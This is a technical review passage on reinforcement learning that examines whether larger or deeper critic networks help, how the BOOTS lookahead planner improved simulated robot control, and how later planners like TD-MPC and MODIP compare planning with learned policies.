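If limited capacity were the usual problem, a bigger network should help. A bigger network can normally represent everything a smaller one of the same kind can, so when it does worse, the problem is in training.

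*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that simply widening or deepening a value network often hurts performance, because the network overfits, becomes unstable or loses its ability to keep learning. In *TQL* (2026), Perry Dong, Hung and colleagues used transformers as Q-functions, and in one comparison a larger model cut the success rate from 46% to 6%. (Perry Dong is not Kefan Dong, but Chelsea Finn is an author of both *TQL* and the expressivity paper.) The larger models had come to attend to only a few of their inputs. When the researchers added a training term that kept attention spread out, scaling up improved performance by up to 43%.

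*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for more conventional networks. Plain Q-networks got worse as they grew, but networks with normalised layers and shortcut connections got better, especially when they learned to sort values into bins instead of predicting a single number. The largest network had a billion parameters. On single tasks the gains levelled off at around 64 million, but they continued past 250 million when one network learned many tasks at once.

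The most dramatic results concern depth. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals with contrastive reinforcement learning. In this method, the value network, or critic, is trained to predict whether a state and action belong to the same attempt as a later state. Increasing the depth from the usual 4 layers to 64 raised the time the robot spent at its goal in each 1,000-step episode two- to fivefold on arm tasks, more than twentyfold in some long mazes and more than fiftyfold on some humanoid tasks. In one humanoid maze, that time kept rising up to 1,024 layers.

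The improvement often came in jumps, at 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. In a maze where the robot had to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic had learned the route around the wall.

Deeper networks also explore better, which gives them better data, so Wang and colleagues ran a test to separate this effect from that of expressivity. One network collected all the experience, and a deep and a shallow learner both trained on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. They attribute the deep learner's advantage to expressivity, but the test does not show whether the shallow network was unable to represent a good Q-function or merely failed to learn one.

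Other results from the same project suggest that the benefit of depth depends on how the network is trained. SAC and similar methods, which train the critic on its own later estimates, gained nothing from using more than 4 layers. Contrastive learning gained little from depth when trained on a fixed set of past data.

Later work on the same kinds of task has matched or beaten the very deep networks with shallower ones. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to predict when the robot will reach the goal and stay there. With 32 layers, their method clearly beat 64-layer contrastive learning in 7 of 12 environments. In a maze four times the usual dimensions, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the contrastive method. *ANCRe* (2026) changes how the layers connect, and its 16-layer networks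 match or beat standard 64-layer ones. Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, kept the standard network and gave the critic three consecutive actions instead of one. Success rates across 11 tasks rose by 93% on average. None of these gains required more layers, so depth had probably helped largely by making learning easier.

Networks can still be too small to perform well. In *FERPO* (2026), halving the critic's width from 124 to 62 units cut the average return on a humanoid walking task from 23.0 to 6.3, and a second algorithm had a similar drop. The experiment used two random seeds per width and did not identify the source of the critic's error.

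In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) suggest that a small Q-network, or critic, fits its targets badly and also produces worse targets, because Q-learning builds each target from the network's own estimates. They varied the critic's width from 256 to 4,096 units and found that wider critics made smaller errors on data held back from training. They then trained a second critic to fit the first one's targets, without letting it influence the learning. When the first critic was small, the second made larger errors on the held-back data, whatever its own size. Widening the first critic reduced the error much more than widening the second.

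## Planning at test time on simulated robots

The one-dimensional environments are small enough for a planner to try every sequence of actions. A planner can't do this for a simulated humanoid, whose 17 motors each take a continuous command. A four-step lookahead covers five actions, so the planner has to choose 85 numbers at once. Dong and colleagues designed BOOTS to apply lookahead to problems of this kind.

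### How BOOTS works

1. Train any algorithm that learns a Q-function, and keep all the experience it collects.
2. If the algorithm has not also learned the dynamics, fit a dynamics network to that experience.
3. At test time, search in each state for the actions with the highest k-step lookahead score. Carry out the first action, then search again from the next state.

Training stays the same and BOOTS needs no extra experience, so any change in the score comes from how the program chooses its actions.

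The search needs only the score of each sequence, not the gradient of the score. Random shooting scores many independent random sequences and keeps the best. With 85 numbers to choose, it can easily miss good plans. If a good plan required every number to fall in a particular half of its range, only about one random sequence in 4 × 10²⁵ would meet that condition.

The cross-entropy method uses each round of samples to guide the next. It might draw 500 sequences from a bell curve, score them and keep the best 50. It then moves the centre of the curve to the average of those 50, sets the width to match their spread, and draws 500 more. After a few rounds most samples lie in a promising region, though not necessarily the best one.

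Planning makes choosing each action slower. With k = 4, five rounds of 500 sequences require 10,000 next-state predictions and 2,500 Q-function evaluations for a single action, while SAC needs one pass through its policy network.

The planner also needs a reward for every imagined step. Dong and colleagues computed these rewards from the known reward function, but the standard observations for two of the robots leave out positions that the calculation requires. So they added horizontal coordinates to Ant's observations and the position of the centre of mass to Humanoid's.

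### Results on four robots

The main experiments used k = 4 and five random seeds, with training curves of up to 400,000 environment steps. The robots were Humanoid, the four-legged Ant, and two simpler runners, HalfCheetah and Walker.

Dong and colleagues added BOOTS to SAC, MBPO and MBSAC. MBPO trains an ensemble of dynamics networks, so the errors of any one network affect the policy less. MBSAC, their own variant, trains only one dynamics network but keeps updating it while generating imagined experience, which provides some of the same variety. MBSAC runs a few times faster than MBPO, with similar scores on Humanoid and somewhat lower scores elsewhere.

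BOOTS made the largest difference on Humanoid, where it clearly improved both SAC and MBSAC. BOOTS-MBSAC also beat MBPO, the previous best method on that task. In their workshop paper, Dong and colleagues report that MBPO combined with BOOTS also beat the earlier methods.

On Ant, BOOTS helped both SAC and MBSAC, but the training algorithm mattered more than the planner. MBSAC was so much weaker than MBPO that BOOTS-MBSAC remained far behind plain MBPO. BOOTS helped little on HalfCheetah and Walker, and the authors suspected that these simpler tasks have much less complicated Q-functions.

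The results do not show how much of BOOTS's gain came from looking ahead. The baseline scores for SAC and MBSAC come from their policy networks, while BOOTS both looks ahead and searches for a high-scoring action instead of accepting the one the policy network proposes. A policy network can lag behind its own Q-function, in which case searching the Q-function directly, with no lookahead (k = 0), would already improve the score. The shortest lookahead in the paper's comparison of horizons is k = 2.

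### True dynamics and longer searches

Dong and colleagues also ran the planner with the simulator's true dynamics on all four robots, to find out whether poor dynamics networks explained the small gains on HalfCheetah and Walker. Because scores varied so much between seeds, the team plotted the gain within each run as well. Planning with the true dynamics improved performance in most cases, by varying amounts, and planning with the learned dynamics did not always match that improvement.

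This complicates the authors' explanation. Where planning with the true dynamics helped but planning with the learned dynamics did not, the Q-function could still be improved, but errors in the dynamics network kept BOOTS from doing so. A small gain from BOOTS is therefore weak evidence that a task has a simple Q-function.

On Humanoid, longer lookahead gave slightly higher scores up to a point, but k = 16 worked badly. The authors suspected that errors in the dynamics had accumulated. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the dynamics network makes an error of size e at each step, and the true dynamics enlarge any existing error by a factor of 1.2. After k steps the total can reach

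e × (1.2ᵏ − 1) / 0.2

The benefit of lookahead grows much more slowly. With exact dynamics and a perfect search, k steps multiply the largest possible error in the Q-values by γᵏ. For γ = 0.99, the two effects compare as follows:

| Steps of lookahead | Largest Q-error remaining | Largest error in the predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 5.4e |
| 8 | 92% | 16.5e |
| 16 | 85% | 87e |

The factor of 1.2 is only an illustration, and real errors can partly cancel. The failure at k = 16 could also come from the search, because the planner then has to choose 289 numbers instead of 85. Running k = 16 with the true dynamics would separate the two explanations, but the paper's test with true dynamics does not cover that horizon.

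### Unfinished training or a limit of the network?

Dong and colleagues presented BOOTS as a remedy for limited expressivity. But lookahead can also make up for unfinished training, as it can on the one-dimensional problems.

The cart in the corridor is an example. A small table can hold its Q* exactly, but lookahead still made up for wrong stored values. Q-learning would eventually have corrected those values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. Lookahead applies the same equation when choosing an action, so it can make some of the corrections that training has not yet made.

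More training can help tell the two cases apart. If the Q-function is merely unfinished, the benefit of planning should shrink as training continues. If the network cannot represent a good Q-function, the benefit should remain after training has converged. (A lasting benefit would not prove a limit of expressivity, though, since training can also get stuck.)

The authors ran this kind of test and found no realistic environment whose optimal Q-function a sufficiently large network could not represent. They tried a version of Humanoid in which the robot must reach a specified goal, a task in which a robot hand turns a cube, a Meta-World task that involves reaching, pushing and placing, and several goal-reaching tasks from meta-learning research. With enough data, SAC found networks that matched the best known performance on all of them. BOOTS let SAC reach good performance with less data, but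 it did not improve performance once SAC had converged.

This result is the paper's most direct evidence about whether expressivity limits performance on realistic tasks, and it goes against the hypothesis in the preprint's abstract. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, where the authors write that the study suggests a significant gap in representation in the benchmark environments as well as in the constructed ones. They took the negative result to mean that networks may have enough capacity for these tasks. They suggested measuring the size of a network's weights instead of its width, and tracking how its complexity changes during training. A Q-function that a network can represent may still take a lot of data to learn.

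The negative result has gaps. The best known performance on a task may be well below the best possible, and a better policy might need a larger network than anyone has trained. The tests also did not include the standard Humanoid running task, where BOOTS gave its largest gain. The Humanoid training curves stop at 400,000 steps, and the paper does not show that SAC or MBSAC had converged by then. Unfinished training seems the more likely explanation for the gain, but the experiments do not establish this.

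### Measuring how hard the functions are to fit

Zhu and colleagues approached the question without a planner. They trained SAC on five MuJoCo tasks: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah, InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. They then trained small networks to reproduce the dynamics, the reward and the Q-function on states that the trained agent visited. To compare quantities with different scales, they used a relative error:

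relative error = average squared error / average squared size of the target

Networks with two hidden layers of 32 units had a much larger relative error for the Q-function than for the dynamics or the reward on all five tasks. Zhu and colleagues report the same pattern for networks ranging from one layer of 16 units to three layers of 64, and for two layers of 128. They also found it with Q-values from a different learning algorithm, and with Q-values they estimated by running the trained policy and adding up its rewards.

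The measurement is weaker evidence about expressivity than it seems. The target, labeled Q* in the paper, was the output of SAC's own Q-networks, which had two hidden layers of 256 units. (The paper's list of settings swaps these two numbers.) A network not much larger than those can represent the target exactly. Smaller networks fitted it poorly after 100 passes through the data, which could be due to limited capacity, slow learning of the target's rapid variations, or both.

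Estimating the Q-values from actual rewards avoids this circularity but adds noise. Zhu and colleagues averaged three runs for each state. The network cannot predict chance differences between runs from the state and action, so they count as error in the Q-function, while the simulator's dynamics have no such noise.

The comparison also favours the dynamics because a simulated robot moves only a little in one step, so its next state is close to its current state, which the network receives as input. If the typical change is a tenth of the state's size, a network that copies its input has a relative error of only 1%. A network can't approximate the Q-function this way. The test would be fairer if the dynamics network predicted the change in state and each error were divided by how much its target varies.

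The gap also does not predict where planning helps. It appears on HalfCheetah and Walker, where BOOTS gained little, and the study did not include Humanoid. Still, measuring it is useful for deciding what a small network should learn, since the dynamics and reward were easier to fit under ordinary training.

### Lookahead in later planners

Searching a few steps ahead and using a learned value for the rest became a standard design in robot control. It is unclear whether later planners of this kind came from BOOTS, and BOOTS was not the first. Dong and colleagues compare it to the tree search in AlphaGo and cite work from 2017 that trained a Q-function and planned ahead with it.

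*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, the first in a line of later planners. Model predictive control means planning a short sequence of actions, carrying out the beginning and planning again, as BOOTS does. TD-MPC compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers and learns to predict how that list changes, along with rewards and values. Unlike BOOTS, it also uses the planner to collect training data, so planning affects what the networks learn. The same paper describes LOOP, a method more similar to BOOTS that adds planning and a learned model to SAC.

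*TD-MPC2* (2023) kept nearly the same planning procedure but changed the networks and their training. Larger networks improved TD-MPC2's performance, which they had not reliably done for the original TD-MPC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control in the mid-2020s and lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

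An agent that plans may perform well for reasons other than planning at test time. *MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon and colleagues, 2026) compares a recent planner with its own policy. The paper does not cite the BOOTS paper, but MODIP's planner also scores a short imagined sequence by its rewards plus a learned value at the end. MODIP's policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions. The policy first learns from recorded demonstrations. The planner then improves on the policy's proposals, and the policy learns to imitate the result.

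| Task | With the planner | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, total reward | 6,081 | 6,044 |
| Hopper, total reward | 3,115 | 3,074 |
| Kitchen (Complete), success rate | 94% | 77% |
| Kitchen (Partial), success rate | 98% | 74% |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the policy network kept almost all of the planner's performance. Whatever the planner had worked out by search, a network could store. The kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm has to complete several jobs in a row, still benefited from planning. That could mean the network cannot represent the better behaviour, or only that it has not finished learning to imitate it. (For HalfCheetah, El Asri and colleagues give 13,775 with the planner and 1,178.7 without. The second figure may be a misprint, because the policy scored 5,108 before any of this extra training.)

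Scores depended heavily on how the planner estimated value at the end of its search. El Asri and colleagues normally use a network that estimates a state's value directly. When they replaced it with a Q-function evaluated at the policy's chosen action, scores fell to 3,278 on Walker2d and 1,483 on Hopper, about half of what their policy normally achieved without a planner. Some of that loss probably came from worse training, since the planner also produces training data. The change also nearly tripled the time needed to act on HalfCheetah, from about 30 to 86 seconds per thousand steps, because the diffusion policy had to run at the end of every imagined sequence.

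In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) come close to supplying the k = 0 comparison that the BOOTS experiments lack. They took a large robot policy trained on demonstrations, left it unchanged, and used a separate Q-function to choose among possible actions, without a learned dynamics model. On ten long manipulation tasks, the policy alone succeeded 90% of the time. Averaging the policy's proposed actions, with more weight on those the Q-function scored highly, raised this to 93%, or six more successes in 200 attempts.

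A wider search did slightly worse than no search. When the planner added random noise to the policy's action and looked for high-scoring variants, success fell to 89.5%. Giridhar and colleagues explain that the noise produced jerky movements unlike anything in the Q-function's training data, and the Q-function wrongly gave some of them high scores. Smoothing the noise brought success back up to 93%. BOOTS has the same risk, because searching for the highest score also finds places where errors in the Q-function or the dynamics network make the score too high.

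After ten rounds of updating the Q-function with the robot's own successes and failures, the unchanged policy succeeded 99% of the time. A robot can therefore improve greatly by choosing better among its policy's proposals, even without looking ahead.

Planning seems to help more on harder tasks. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports little or no gain over the policy alone in some cases, but a notable gain on its more complex manipulation tasks when the planner used gradients to improve its actions. Search also most needs a policy to guide it on hard tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that drew its starting proposals from a plain bell curve instead of the learned policy, using 512 candidate sequences and extra rounds of improvement. On one task this planner averaged a total reward of 7, while the policy acting alone averaged 458. On another the two were nearly equal, at 554 and 564. Although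 a planner can in theory do without a network that stores good behaviour, in practice it often relies on one to guide its search when there are many motors to control.
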